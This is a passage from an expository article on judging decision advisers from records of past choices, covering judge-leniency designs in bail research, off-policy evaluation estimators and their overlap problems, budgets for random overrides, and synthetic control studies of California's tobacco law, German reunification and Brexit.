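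Estimates of who benefits were worse than estimates of the average effect. In the randomized data, the estimated effects for different kinds of men ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the larger survey as the comparison group, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, even though one of the methods used had closely matched the trial's average. This matters because an adviser who recommends training for some people and not others is useful only if the effects differ in the way the adviser thinks.

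Adjustment can work when the records contain the right information. Imbens and Xu also examined a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, with earnings data available for each of the six years before they won. Those data passed the placebo tests easily.

### Judges of differing leniency

In their bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with unrecorded reasons by comparing judges, which doesn't require recording the reasons. New York courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. One judge might well have released a defendant whom another jailed, so the lenient judges' cases show what happens when people whom stricter judges would have held go free.

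The algorithm in the study predicted whether a defendant would miss court from information available at the hearing, such as the current charge and past record, but not race, ethnicity or gender. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants, and 150 of those miss court. Strict judges, with similar cases, release 800, of whom 120 miss court. The analyst takes the lenient judges' 900 released defendants and removes the 100 the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. If 50 of those 100 missed court, the remaining 800 account for 100 missed hearings. The algorithm would then match the strict judges' release rate with 20 fewer missed hearings, preventing 0.5 missed hearings per extra jailing compared with the strict judges' 0.3.

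This method, called *contraction*, doesn't require guessing unseen outcomes, because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released. But it tests the algorithm combined with lenient judges' screening, not the algorithm alone. It also can't test a policy that releases more people than those judges do.

To simulate a policy for everyone, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assign outcomes to defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. They first assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, then varied that assumption to allow for information that judges could see but the data lacked. For example, if 30% of similar released defendants missed court, an analyst might try rates of 30%, 40% and 50% for the jailed ones.

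The published version reports that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime (the 2017 working paper had 24.8% and 42.0%). "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. With the jailing rate unchanged, the share of all defendants who fail to appear would fall from 11.2% to about 8.4%. With crime unchanged, the share in jail would fall from 26.4% to about 15%.

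Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how the extra people jailed by stricter judges came from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants with serious charges as dangerous. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of their disadvantage was inconsistency. All these simulations assume that courts follow the algorithm, but showing the Dane County judge a recommendation changed few decisions.

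Other researchers have turned differences between judges into formal estimates. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assigned judge as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects whether a defendant goes free but is otherwise unrelated to the defendant's behaviour. In the example above, their formula for the share of all defendants who would miss court if released gives

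$$\frac{0.15 - 0.12}{0.90 - 0.80} = 0.30.$$

This can't be right, because the lenient judges' cases show that the share is at least 15%, if none of the 100 people they jailed would have missed court, and at most 25%, if all of them would have. The formula assumes that a more lenient judge is equally likely to change the decision for safe and risky defendants, but in the example, the people released only by lenient judges are riskier than average. Chen, Li and Mao consider this assumption too strong for many settings and also derive upper and lower limits that don't require it.

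Another option is to extrapolate to a judge who releases everyone. The share of released defendants who miss court rises from 15% for strict judges to 16.7% for lenient ones, and extending that line to a judge who releases everyone gives 18.3%. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used judge assignment to estimate average misconduct risk by race. They found that two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York came from the disparate impact of release decisions rather than from differences in risk. Such estimates are more reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because less extrapolation is needed.

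### What the judges were trying to do

Judges may have jailed or released people for reasons unrelated to the predicted outcome. Suppose a judge releases a single parent who has a 40% chance of missing court, because jail would put the children into care. An algorithm that jails the parent reduces missed hearings, and the evaluation counts this as an improvement because nobody measured the harm to the children. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) identifies two obstacles to calling a judge's decision a mistake. The judge may have other goals, such as being more lenient with younger defendants, and may have information that nobody else can see.

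Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly to limit this problem, since New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight. They also checked other aims judges might have. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The gains also remained when the researchers allowed for judges giving weight to a defendant's job or marriage. These checks cover only the aims the researchers thought of and could measure.

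In a 2024 reanalysis of the New York cases that made weaker assumptions about what judges want, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The 20% is a share of judges, although Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* described it as algorithms being 20% more accurate. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan found that an algorithm did better when it replaced judges only in the decisions where they made systematic mistakes. When it replaced them in every decision, the result depended on how the court weighed needless jailing against misconduct. The data therefore support the narrower use of the algorithm more strongly than full replacement.

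### Checks before trusting an estimate

In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) tested six estimators on rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as sending an offer to the 20% of customers most likely to respond. Li simulated the past decisions, so the true choice probabilities were known. On the data sets where the rule's true value was known exactly, the median error was about 3% of that value for the outcome model and the doubly robust estimate, and 5.7% for plain weighting.

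The first check is how often past decision makers took the options the adviser recommends. In Li's most demanding setting, the effective sample size fell from 56% of the recorded cases when past decisions had followed the same scores as the new rule to 19% when they had followed unrelated ones. The share of tests in which plain weighting was off by more than 10% rose from 8% to 32%. Every option had at least a 2% chance of being chosen in these tests, so no weight exceeded 50 and clipping made no difference. When Li lowered the minimum to 0.5%, clipping reduced the typical error of plain weighting from 11% to 9%, while the doubly robust estimate hardly changed.

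A low effective sample size was a good warning that one set of records was riskier to use than another. When one estimate was risky and the other safe, the risky one had the lower effective sample size 85% of the time. The measure was nearly useless for telling which of several policies a single set of records could evaluate best. Li also found that the exact cut-off for a worrying value differed between data sets, so an analyst shouldn't adopt one from a published study.

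The analyst should also check the choice probabilities, which most organizations never record. When Li estimated them from the data, the share of tests in which plain weighting was off by more than 10% rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the method. The doubly robust estimate was almost unaffected. Li warns that the simulated decisions were unusually hard to model, so the errors may be smaller with real records. The analyst can check the probabilities by comparing the weighted cases with the full set. In the drug example, the right weights turn 500 mild and 100 severe patients into 1,000 of each, while a constant weight leaves five times as many mild patients as severe ones.

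Poor estimates of the choice probabilities can also make the effective sample size larger when the estimate of the adviser's value is less reliable. If the analyst assumes that every case had the same choice probability, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is the number of cases that match the recommendation. In Li's tests, this number was highest where the estimates were worst, and using it to identify the riskier estimate worked only 5% of the time. A flexible model of past choices made the effective sample size a useful warning again, although plain weighting was least accurate with that model. An analyst could therefore use such a model to check reliability and the doubly robust method to make the estimate.

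The analyst needs to test the outcome model separately for each option, on cases not used to fit it. On one data set, replacing a good model with a crude one raised the error of estimates based on the outcome model alone from 3.6% to 9.9%, but raised the error of doubly robust estimates only from 3.7% to 4.9%.

An adviser's estimated value can be too high if the same outcomes were used to build the adviser, because a rule learned from these cases will partly fit chance variation in their outcomes. In Li's two main data sets with known effects, this inflated the doubly robust estimate by 7% and 24% of the true value. Refitting only the outcome model on separate cases made the bias worse. Learning the rule on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92% across eight settings, though this evaluates the method of building rules rather than the final rule. Seven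 of those settings use the same people with different simulated outcomes, so they are less varied than eight separate data sets would be.

Comparing many advisers creates a similar bias even if none of them has seen the data. Suppose 20 advisers all have a true success rate of 60%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 5 points. The highest estimate will be about 69% on average. The analyst should compare all the advisers on the same records and evaluate the winner again on fresh cases.

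None of these checks detects an unrecorded reason. A placebo test sometimes can, if the records include an earlier result that the decision couldn't have affected. A small trial is better, because it lets an organization repeat LaLonde's comparison on its own cases. With 400 cases per option and success rates near 50%, the trial's estimate of the difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal an error as large as the one in the frailty example, where A looked 14 points better in the records but B was actually 10 points better. The trial would probably miss a bias of 3 points, which could still change which of two good advisers ranks higher.

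## When the advice is always followed

A company that follows every recommendation an adviser makes can calculate how often that advice succeeds, but it cannot tell whether different advice would have been better. Suppose it has followed the same adviser in all 2,000 of its decisions. Wherever a rival adviser disagrees, the company had zero probability of choosing the rival's option, so it has never seen that option's result.

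The usual estimators still produce a number when the advice is always followed. Suppose a rival policy would have made the same recommendation in 85% of the cases, and those cases succeeded 55% of the time. Nobody took the rival's option in the other 15%, so those cases add nothing to the plain weighted estimate, which is 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.47, as if the rival would have failed in all of them. The self-normalized estimate leaves them out and gives 0.55, as if the rival would have done equally well there. An outcome model predicts the missing results from other cases. The doubly robust estimate uses the same predictions, because there are no observed results to correct them. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) calls the assumption behind such extrapolation strong and unverifiable.

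The problem doesn't show up in the reported standard error either. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) point out in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that if the data contain only options the new policy would never take, plain weighting estimates that policy's value as zero, with zero variance.

### Finding the gap in the records

An analyst can start by counting how often the decision maker took each option in each kind of case. The lack of outcomes for rejected options is obvious if the decision maker never overrode the adviser, but it can be easy to miss if there were a few overrides.

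Suppose an adviser recommends drug A for all of a hospital's 2,000 patients, but physicians give drug B to 40 of them. An analyst who assumes every patient was equally likely to get B estimates that probability at 2% and gives each of the 40 a weight of 50. But suppose all 40 were among the 50 patients with kidney disease. The probability of getting B was then 80% for those 50 patients and zero for the other 1,950. If 20 of the 40 recovered, the analyst would report a 50% recovery rate on B for all patients, based only on people with kidney disease.

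Comparing the weighted cases with the full set exposes this error, because kidney patients make up all of the weighted B group but only 2.5% of the hospital's patients. The check fails if physicians acted on something missing from the records, so the hospital should ask for a reason with every override. If the reasons are all exceptional, such as an allergy to A, the overrides provide no evidence about ordinary patients.

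More detailed records make it less likely that an unrecorded reason influenced the choice, but they also divide the cases into smaller groups, some of which always received the same option. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) describes failures and near-failures of overlap as practically unavoidable in large systems with many recorded characteristics.

The Dane County judge and the clinicians at Penda often overrode advice, but their reported override rates don't show whether people override less as they get used to an adviser. An organization therefore needs to track its own override rate over time, separately for ordinary and unusual cases, because overrides could disappear in ordinary cases while the overall rate stays steady.

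### Worst-case limits

Without any further assumption, an analyst can still calculate the best and worst possible results. If $s$ is the rival's unknown success rate in the disputed cases, the rival's value is

$$V = 0.85 \times 0.55 + 0.15\,s.$$

Since $s$ must lie between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0.47 and 0.62. The distance between these limits equals the share of disputed cases, however many records there are. Khan and colleagues trace such limits to the economist Charles Manski.

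These limits can't show which adviser is better if the current adviser had both successes and failures in the disputed cases, because the range for the difference then always includes zero. Suppose the current adviser's options succeeded in 40% of the disputed cases and 53% of all cases. The rival could be up to 6 points worse overall (if $s = 0$) or up to 9 points better (if $s = 1$). The limits do cap the possible gain, so if switching is worthwhile only for an improvement of more than 9 points, the company can reject the rival without further study.

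### Assuming that similar cases have similar results

The range narrows if the analyst is willing to limit how quickly the success rate can change from one kind of case to another. Khan and colleagues assume that the average results $\mu$ of an option in two kinds of case differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them:

$$|\mu(x_1) - \mu(x_2)| \le L\, d(x_1, x_2).$$

Suppose the company has built wind only at sites with a mean wind speed above seven metres per second, and wind plants just above that speed make a profit 55% of the time. The rival would also build wind at sites between six and seven metres per second. If the chance of profit changes by at most 20 points per metre per second, a site at 6.5 metres per second must have a chance between 45% and 65%. If the disputed 15% of sites average 6.5 metres per second, the rival's value lies between 0.535 and 0.565. If the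 analyst also assumes that less wind never raises the chance of profit, the upper limit on the rival's value falls to 0.55.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page in which Yahoo chose the featured article at random. They kept only the visits that fitted a rule under which some users saw only the more promising articles, then used those visits to evaluate rules that restricted fewer users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits had no overlap. An outcome model alone overestimated the click rates. With $L = 1$, the smoothness limits were 74% to 92% closer together than the worst-case limits.

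$L$ is hard to choose. The data can show that a value is too small, if results already change faster than that among the observed cases. In another test, with $L = 2$, the limits contained the true value in 86% of samples of 5,000 cases but in only about 10% of samples of 10,000, mostly because the larger samples contradicted the assumption and left the limits undefined. But the data can't confirm that a value is large enough, because results might change faster where nobody has tried the option. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend working backwards from the decision. A company that would adopt one of the Yahoo rules only if its click rate were at least 4.5% can calculate that the rule meets this threshold for any $L$ up to 0.5, then judge whether such a limit is believable. The method is also less useful when many characteristics are recorded, because most cases are then far apart.

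### Cases on either side of a cut-off

A rule with a sharp cut-off treats nearly identical cases differently. For example, a site with a mean wind speed of 7.1 gets a wind plant, while one with 6.9 gets a solar plant. If nothing else changes abruptly at 7, the difference in results between such sites is the effect of building a wind plant there instead of a solar plant. The comparison fails if people can move cases across the cut-off, for instance if a surveyor who favours wind records 6.9 as 7.1.

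*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to rules with many inputs. For each case, the analyst makes small random changes to the recorded characteristics, runs the rule on each altered version and notes how often it picks each option. A case where the rule picks both options is close to a boundary. The analyst then compares the results of the two options among these cases, adjusting for how often the rule picked each one. The analyst must be able to run the rule again, which is possible with an AI adviser if the company has kept the version it used, but usually not with a human adviser.

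Going from the boundary to a whole policy takes another assumption, that the difference between the options is the same in every kind of case. If $\beta$ is that difference, then

$$V(\text{new policy}) = V(\text{old policy}) + \beta \times (\text{change in the share receiving the option}).$$

If a coupon raises spending by $5 per customer, giving it to 90% of customers instead of 80% raises average spending by 50 cents.

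Narita and colleagues applied the method to a coupon offer at Mercari, an online marketplace. A model predicted how much the coupon would affect each new customer who had not yet bought anything, and Mercari offered it to the top 80%. Among all 89,486 customers, those with the coupon spent less than those without it, by 17% of average spending, apparently because the rule chose people who were unlikely to buy. Near the cut-off, the coupon raised spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on how wide a range around the cut-off the researchers used.

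Mercari keeps 10% of each sale, so a wider campaign is profitable if purchases rise by more than $10 for every extra dollar of coupons used. The estimates ranged from $80 to $134 but were imprecise. The narrowest neighbourhood had 2,758 customers and gave an estimate of $80 with a standard error of $130, while the widest had 9,602 and gave $92 with a standard error of $28. If the coupon's effect varies between customers, the result applies only to those near the cut-off. In that case, it supports offering the coupon to slightly more people but shows little about the customers with the lowest predicted effects.

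In a simulation where a fixed rule made every choice, the method's typical error was about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for an outcome model of the wrong form. The simulation satisfied the method's assumption that the options differ by the same amount in every case.

### Borrowing from other sites and periods

Another organization may have tried the options that this one never takes. Suppose one hospital always follows an adviser who recommends drug A, and 60% of its patients recover. A second hospital, with similar patients, chose between the drugs at random, and 50% recovered with A and 55% with B. The analyst has to decide which features of the second hospital's results also apply to the first. If the 5-point difference applies, 65% of the first hospital's patients would recover with B, so B is better. If the 55% recovery rate applies instead, B is worse than A.

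*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) groups similar sites and weights each result using the probability of that choice across the whole group. An outcome model accounts for the differences between sites. This requires only that at least one site in the group took each option the new policy might take. The estimate is unbiased if the model's errors at the other sites match those at the site being evaluated. In tests with data from a real recommendation system, the method did better than existing ones, particularly when the site being evaluated had few records and many untried options.

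A company that has changed advisers can use its own earlier records in a similar way. Narita and colleagues describe an older approach that treats a series of different policies as one policy that chooses at random. This approach would mislead the company if something else, such as the subsidy for wind power, changed at the same time as the adviser.

Tamano uses earlier information about the same cases. Suppose a clinic gives a drug only to patients whose blood pressure is above 150 today, and to all of them. Among patients who had the same reading last month, some are now above 150 and get the drug, while others are below and don't. Overlap therefore exists for last month's reading but not for today's. Tamano proves that weighting by the earlier reading gives an unbiased estimate if, among patients with the same earlier reading and treatment, the outcome model's error doesn't depend on today's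 reading. This is a strong assumption because today's reading decided the treatment. In Tamano's experiments, its advantage over standard methods grew with the share of cases that lacked overlap.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) argues that data from several sites are rarely available. For websites that always rank items in the same order, it uses the randomness in users' clicks in place of the missing randomness in the ranking. This helps only if people still choose among several options after the recommendation, and a company building a single power plant does not.

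### A budget for deliberate overrides

An organization that is still making decisions can collect the missing evidence by overriding the adviser at random. If it does so in 5% of 2,000 decisions, it gets about 100 results for the alternative. If the alternative's success rate is near 50%, the standard error of the estimated rate is $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$. If that rate is 10 percentage points lower than the recommended action's, the overrides result in about ten fewer successes.

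| Override rate | Alternatives taken | Standard error | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 20% | 400 | 0.025 | 40 |

Halving the error takes four times as many random overrides of the advice, so if the advised action is better, the organization loses four times as many successes, regardless of how many decisions it makes. If the alternative turns out to be 10 percentage points better, 100 overrides gain about ten successes, and switching to the alternative would gain about 200 over the next 2,000 decisions. If the organization pays the adviser by a decision score, the random draws that select the overrides can also help give the adviser a reason to forecast honestly.

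When the purpose is to test a particular rival, overrides are wasted on cases where the two advisers agree. In the earlier example, they disagree in 300 of the 2,000 cases. A 5% override rate would produce only 15 results for the rival's options in those cases, and the disputed cases would add about 1.9 points to the standard error of the rival's value. Using all 100 overrides on disputed cases would reduce that to less than 0.8 points.

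Even very few overrides can be better than none. Douglas and colleagues derive a threshold for the probability of trying an option, above which the error of a plain weighted estimate is certain to fall. With 300 similar cases and an option that succeeds half the time, the threshold is about 0.7%, or two overrides.

### Near-ties and confident recommendations

Overrides do the least harm where the adviser thinks the options are nearly equal. Suppose that in half of the 2,000 cases, the adviser estimates that the options' success rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. If the adviser is right, making all 100 overrides in those cases loses at most two successes on average. With a standard error of 5 percentage points, the test is too imprecise to show which of two nearly equal options is better, but it would probably detect a 15-point advantage that the adviser had missed.

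Testing only the cases where the adviser is unsure gives no information about the cases where it is confident, and mistakes there would do the most harm. Suppose that in 1,000 confident cases the adviser gives the recommended option a 70% chance of success and the alternative 40%. If the recommended option succeeds 70% of the time but the alternative would succeed 80% of the time, following the adviser produces 100 fewer successes than choosing the alternative. Overriding the adviser in 1% of these cases would produce ten results for the alternative and, if the adviser is right, lose three successes on average. If the alternative's true chance were 40%, eight or more of the ten would succeed only about 1% of the time, so even this small test could expose a large error. The organization should leave out cases where the alternative would be dangerous, though it can then only put limits on the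 results there.

Keeping a minimum probability on every option can also speed up learning. In *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025) study a system that updates its policy after every decision without such a minimum. They prove that its average results still approach those of the best policy available to it, provided that policies nearly as good as the best one also make similar choices. In one intermediate case, making 100 times as many decisions raises the guaranteed limit on total losses about tenfold without the minimum and about sevenfold with it. With or without the minimum, near-ties slow learning because they allow policies to perform almost equally well while choosing differently.

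Douglas and colleagues work out which choice probabilities give the most accurate estimate of a rival's value, leaving aside the harm from bad results during the test. If the company knows nothing about the options or the rival, equal probabilities minimize the worst possible error. If it knows both, each option's probability should be proportional to the rival's probability of taking it, multiplied by the square root of its success rate. For example, suppose two options succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and the rival would take the better one 10% of the time. The company should then take the better one 25% of the time. This gives a more accurate estimate than using the rival's own probabilities, and more successes during the test.

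If the rival always makes one definite recommendation per case, the best test is to follow it. If the company may want to test either of two such rivals whose options succeed equally often, it should split the disputed cases evenly between them. If it is three times as likely to want to test the first, the split should be 63 to 37 in favor of the first.

A good design can help a lot when there are many options. In one simulation with 10,000 options, 1,000 results from the ten with the best predictions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 results spread evenly over all of them. The rival also chose among those ten, so the test covered nearly all of its choices. If a rival chose options outside the ten, the same design would give a biased estimate, and more data would not remove the bias.

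These results come from theory and simulation, and they apply to plain weighting, which uses only the successes. If the analyst estimated the failure rate instead, the same formula would favour options that often fail. Douglas and colleagues leave doubly robust estimates to future work, so these probabilities may not be optimal for a company that uses such estimates.

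## Judging a single large decision against similar cases

A country that passes one pension law, or a company that merges once with its largest rival, has no past decisions to reweight and can't override its adviser at random. It can still compare itself with others that were in a similar position and did something else. Researchers used to pick such comparisons by judgement. The economist David Card, for example, studied how the Cuban refugees who arrived in 1980 affected unemployment in Miami by comparing it with four other American cities. Critics could question his choice of cities.

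*Synthetic control* replaces that judgement with a calculation. The analyst compares the deciding unit with a weighted average of several units that didn't take the option, choosing the weights so that the average matches the deciding unit's record before the decision. Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country.

### Building the comparison

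Suppose a region abolishes its payroll tax on an economist's advice, while two other regions, North and South, keep theirs. The table gives an index of employment.

| | Two years before | One year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region that abolished the tax | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| North | 90 | 100 | 108 |
| South | 120 | 130 | 138 |
| Two thirds North, one third South | 100 | 110 | 118 |

The analyst looks for weights that are never negative, add up to one and reproduce the region's score in the years before the decision. Weights of 2/3 on North and 1/3 on South fit both years exactly. After the decision, the same weights give 2/3 × 108 + 1/3 × 138 = 118, so the estimated effect is 130 − 118 = 12 points. Attributing all of the region's growth to the decision would have given an estimate of 20 points.

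In general, if $Y_{1t}$ is the deciding unit's result in year $t$ and $Y_{jt}$ is that of comparison unit $j$, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}.$$

An exact fit is rare in real data. The analyst therefore chooses the weights $w_j$ that minimize

$$\sum_h v_h \Big( X_{h1} - \sum_j w_j X_{hj} \Big)^2,$$

where the $X_h$ are earlier results and other predictors, such as income, and $v_h$ sets how much each predictor counts.

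The ban on negative weights keeps the comparison within the range of what the other units did. Ordinary regression also uses a weighted average of those units, but it allows negative weights. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) gives the regression weights for a study of how reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's GDP per person. Greece gets a weight of −0.09, so faster growth in Greece would lower the estimate of West Germany's GDP per person without reunification.

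A mixture that reproduces the past should also predict the future if the same forces continue to affect all the units. A rise in the oil price hurts a manufacturing region more than a farming one. A mixture that has moved with the region through twenty years of such shocks is probably about as sensitive to them as the region, even if nobody has measured that sensitivity. The two years in the table would be far too few. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, prove for a model of this kind that the possible bias shrinks as the number of earlier periods grows, if the mixture fits those periods.

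### California's tobacco programme

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller applied the method to Proposition 99, a 1988 California law that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. They had annual cigarette sales from 1970 to 2000, including 19 years before the law took effect. They excluded states that introduced large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own, which left 38 for comparison.

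The average of those 38 states was a poor match, with sales of 114 packs per person in 1988 against California's 90. The best mixture was 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. Its sales had followed California's closely since 1970 and were 92 packs per person in 1988. After the law, California's sales fell below the level the mixture predicted. The gap was about 26 packs per person by 2000, and the average reduction from 1989 to 2000 was almost 20 packs, or about 25%.

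An earlier study used regression to compare California with the rest of the country and estimated a reduction of 14 packs by 1997, while synthetic control estimates 24. Abadie and colleagues attribute part of the difference to states such as Massachusetts, which passed similar laws in the 1990s. The earlier study kept these states in the comparison, which made California's law look less effective.

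### How unusual the gap is

California would not have matched the mixture perfectly even if the law had done nothing. To find out how large a gap chance could produce, the analyst runs another kind of placebo test, treating each comparison unit in turn as if it had made the decision and building a mixture for it from the others. If many of these units show gaps as large as California's, then California's gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

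For some states, no average of the others fits well even before the law, so their gaps afterward mean little. New Hampshire, for example, had the highest cigarette sales of the comparison states in every year before the law, and no average of other states can reproduce the highest value. Abadie and colleagues therefore divide each state's average squared gap after the law by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. The p-value is the share of all states, including California, whose ratio is at least that high, which is 1/39, or 0.026.

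This share can never be smaller than one divided by the number of units, including the one where the decision was made. With 19 comparison units, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, however large the decision's effect. The German study had 16 comparison countries, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/17, or about 0.059, and its result could not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

In *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024, revised 2025), Lei and Sudijono leave out two units at a time. The number of comparisons then grows with the square of the number of units, which gives a finer scale of p-values. For California, their test gives a p-value of 0.024. Its proven limit on false alarms is slightly weaker than the usual standard (with 17 units, a 5% test might raise a false alarm 5.9% of the time), but in simulations with the cigarette data the actual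 rate stayed below the target.

Both tests treat the decision as if a lottery had assigned it to one of the units. Lei and Sudijono calculated that California's result might lose significance at the 5% level if some states' chances of passing such a law differed from an equal share by more than a factor of about 1.4. They call this robust to moderate departures, but the margin is narrow for a state where smoking had been falling faster than elsewhere since the late 1970s. For some decisions, such a lottery is hard to imagine. Abadie points out that if German reunification had been assigned to France instead, it is unclear whom France would have reunified with.

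### The dispute over Brexit

Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of comparison. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) combine international comparisons with a survey of British firms, and estimate that Brexit had reduced British GDP by 6% to 8% by 2025. Bloomberg's *Brexit Hit to UK Economy Double Official Estimate, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the government's independent forecaster puts the loss at 4%.

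Other comparisons show no damage. Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025) points out that Britain has done about as well since the referendum as France and Germany, or as the average of the G7 group of large rich economies, because several of those countries also grew slowly. Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, objects that one of Bloom and colleagues' approaches lets an algorithm choose the countries. He also considers the result possible but unlikely, because the British economy has grown by about 12% since 2016, and another 8% would have made it the fastest-growing in the G7 apart from the United States.

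Jessop's check is sensible, because people can judge for themselves the claim about the world behind a synthetic Britain. But France and Germany aren't a better guide just because they are familiar. An analyst can test either comparison by measuring how well it would have predicted British growth over, say, the ten years before the vote. The firm survey also helps, since it doesn't depend on which countries the analyst picks.

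The length of time is a more serious problem. Abadie and colleagues ended their tobacco study after about a decade, which they thought was a reasonable limit for such predictions. The Brexit estimates cover nearly as long, a period that included a pandemic and a jump in energy prices, both of which hurt some countries much more than others. A gap of 2 or 3 points between estimates is therefore not surprising, and comparing countries alone probably can't settle which is right.

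### How the comparison goes wrong

When the fit is poor, the mixture and the unit differ even before the decision. The gap afterward is then partly the same error, and Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method in that case. An analyst can sometimes match growth rates when levels won't match, but growth rates are noisier. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) addresses how to state the uncertainty when the fit is only approximate.

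A close fit can mislead too. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, give an extreme example with only one year of data before the decision. The deciding unit's true average is 1, every other unit's is 0, and all of them fluctuate at random. With enough units, the analyst can easily find a mixture that scored 1 that year, but it has to be made of units that scored high by chance. In later years the mixture averages 0, so a decision that had no effect appears to have added 1 point.

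Pickett and colleagues also ran simulations based on Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenues since 1982. They compared nine versions of synthetic control and related methods on data with a known true effect. The version that most closely fit the period before the policy ranked first in accuracy more often than it held any other rank, but its third most common rank was last. They recommend including other predictors of the outcome, even when leaving them out improves the fit.

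A better test of the fit is to pretend the decision came earlier. Abadie moved German reunification back to 1980 and built the mixture without later data. The mixture still followed West Germany closely until 1990, and a gap opened around the time of the actual reunification.

This test can also reveal *anticipation*, where people react before a decision takes effect. Firms that know the payroll tax will end next year may start hiring now, so a gap opens before the tax ends. The analyst can correct for this by setting the start date before anyone could have reacted. Choosing too early a date does little harm, because the method estimates each year's effect separately and the extra years will just show effects near zero. For Brexit, the start date has to be no later than the referendum, although the process of leaving wasn't complete until 2023, according to the NBER's *Measuring Brexit’s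 Economic Toll on the United Kingdom*.

*Spillovers* arise when the decision also affects the comparison units. Suppose abolishing the payroll tax drew jobs away from North, which would otherwise have scored 111 instead of 108. The mixture should then have scored 120, so the real effect was 10 points instead of 12. Analysts can look for this problem by checking which units have the largest weights. In the German study, Austria has 42% of the weight. If reunification diverted trade and investment from Austria, the mixture grew too slowly, and the study understates what reunification cost West Germany. Dropping Austria would remove this bias but might worsen the fit. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) keeps affected units in the mixture and subtracts an estimate of the effect on them.

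Unrelated events can distort the result in a similar way. If a comparison unit had a banking crisis, the estimate will change when the analyst leaves that unit out. Abadie left out each of the five countries in the German mixture in turn, and every version still showed a loss. No comparison can reveal an event that hits only the deciding unit. If a car factory opened in the region in the year the tax ended, the 12 points would include its jobs, and the analyst would find out only by knowing the region. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026) addresses shocks that reach every unit but affect the deciding unit in a way no mixture can reproduce. An energy crisis would be an example if the deciding country relied on imported gas more than any of the others.

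Finally, an analyst can try many versions and publish the one with the most convenient answer. Pickett and colleagues tested how much the versions can differ, using data that described each state by its shares of three racial groups, four levels of education and five kinds of work. Because the shares in each set add up to 100%, analysts usually leave one out of each, which gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 possible versions. The choice doesn't affect the predictions of an ordinary regression, but in synthetic control it can change how much each predictor counts, and so the weights. Across the 60 versions, the standard deviation of the estimates was between about 5% and 55% of the outcome's standard deviation. The spread was widest with the default settings of the statistics program Stata and narrower with those of R.

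Such a search is hard to detect in a published study unless the analyst reports all the reasonable versions, but it is easier to prevent. Because the weights depend only on data from before the decision, an analyst can publish them before the results exist, or even before the decision, as Abadie points out. A government could file them with its adviser's forecast.

### Options that nobody took

With the weights on file, a later evaluator could compare the economist's forecast for the payroll tax, say a gain of 10 points, with the estimated gain of 12, though that would still be only one result.

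The estimate also covers only one alternative. North and South kept their tax, so the 12 points are the gain over keeping it. If the economist considered halving the tax but advised against it, and no similar region halved its own, the data can't show how halving it would have turned out. The tobacco study compares the whole Californian programme with having no large programme, so it can't show whether the tax would have worked as well without the campaigns. No mixture of other countries can show what would have happened if Britain had left the European Union but stayed in its single market.

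An analyst can estimate what would have happened if a unit had taken the option it rejected by building the mixture from units that did take it, provided several similar ones did so at about the same time. Only four states introduced formal tobacco programmes between 1989 and 2000, too few to closely match most of the states that didn't. If nobody has tried the option, the analyst would need a model to simulate the result.

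## Simulating the option that was not taken

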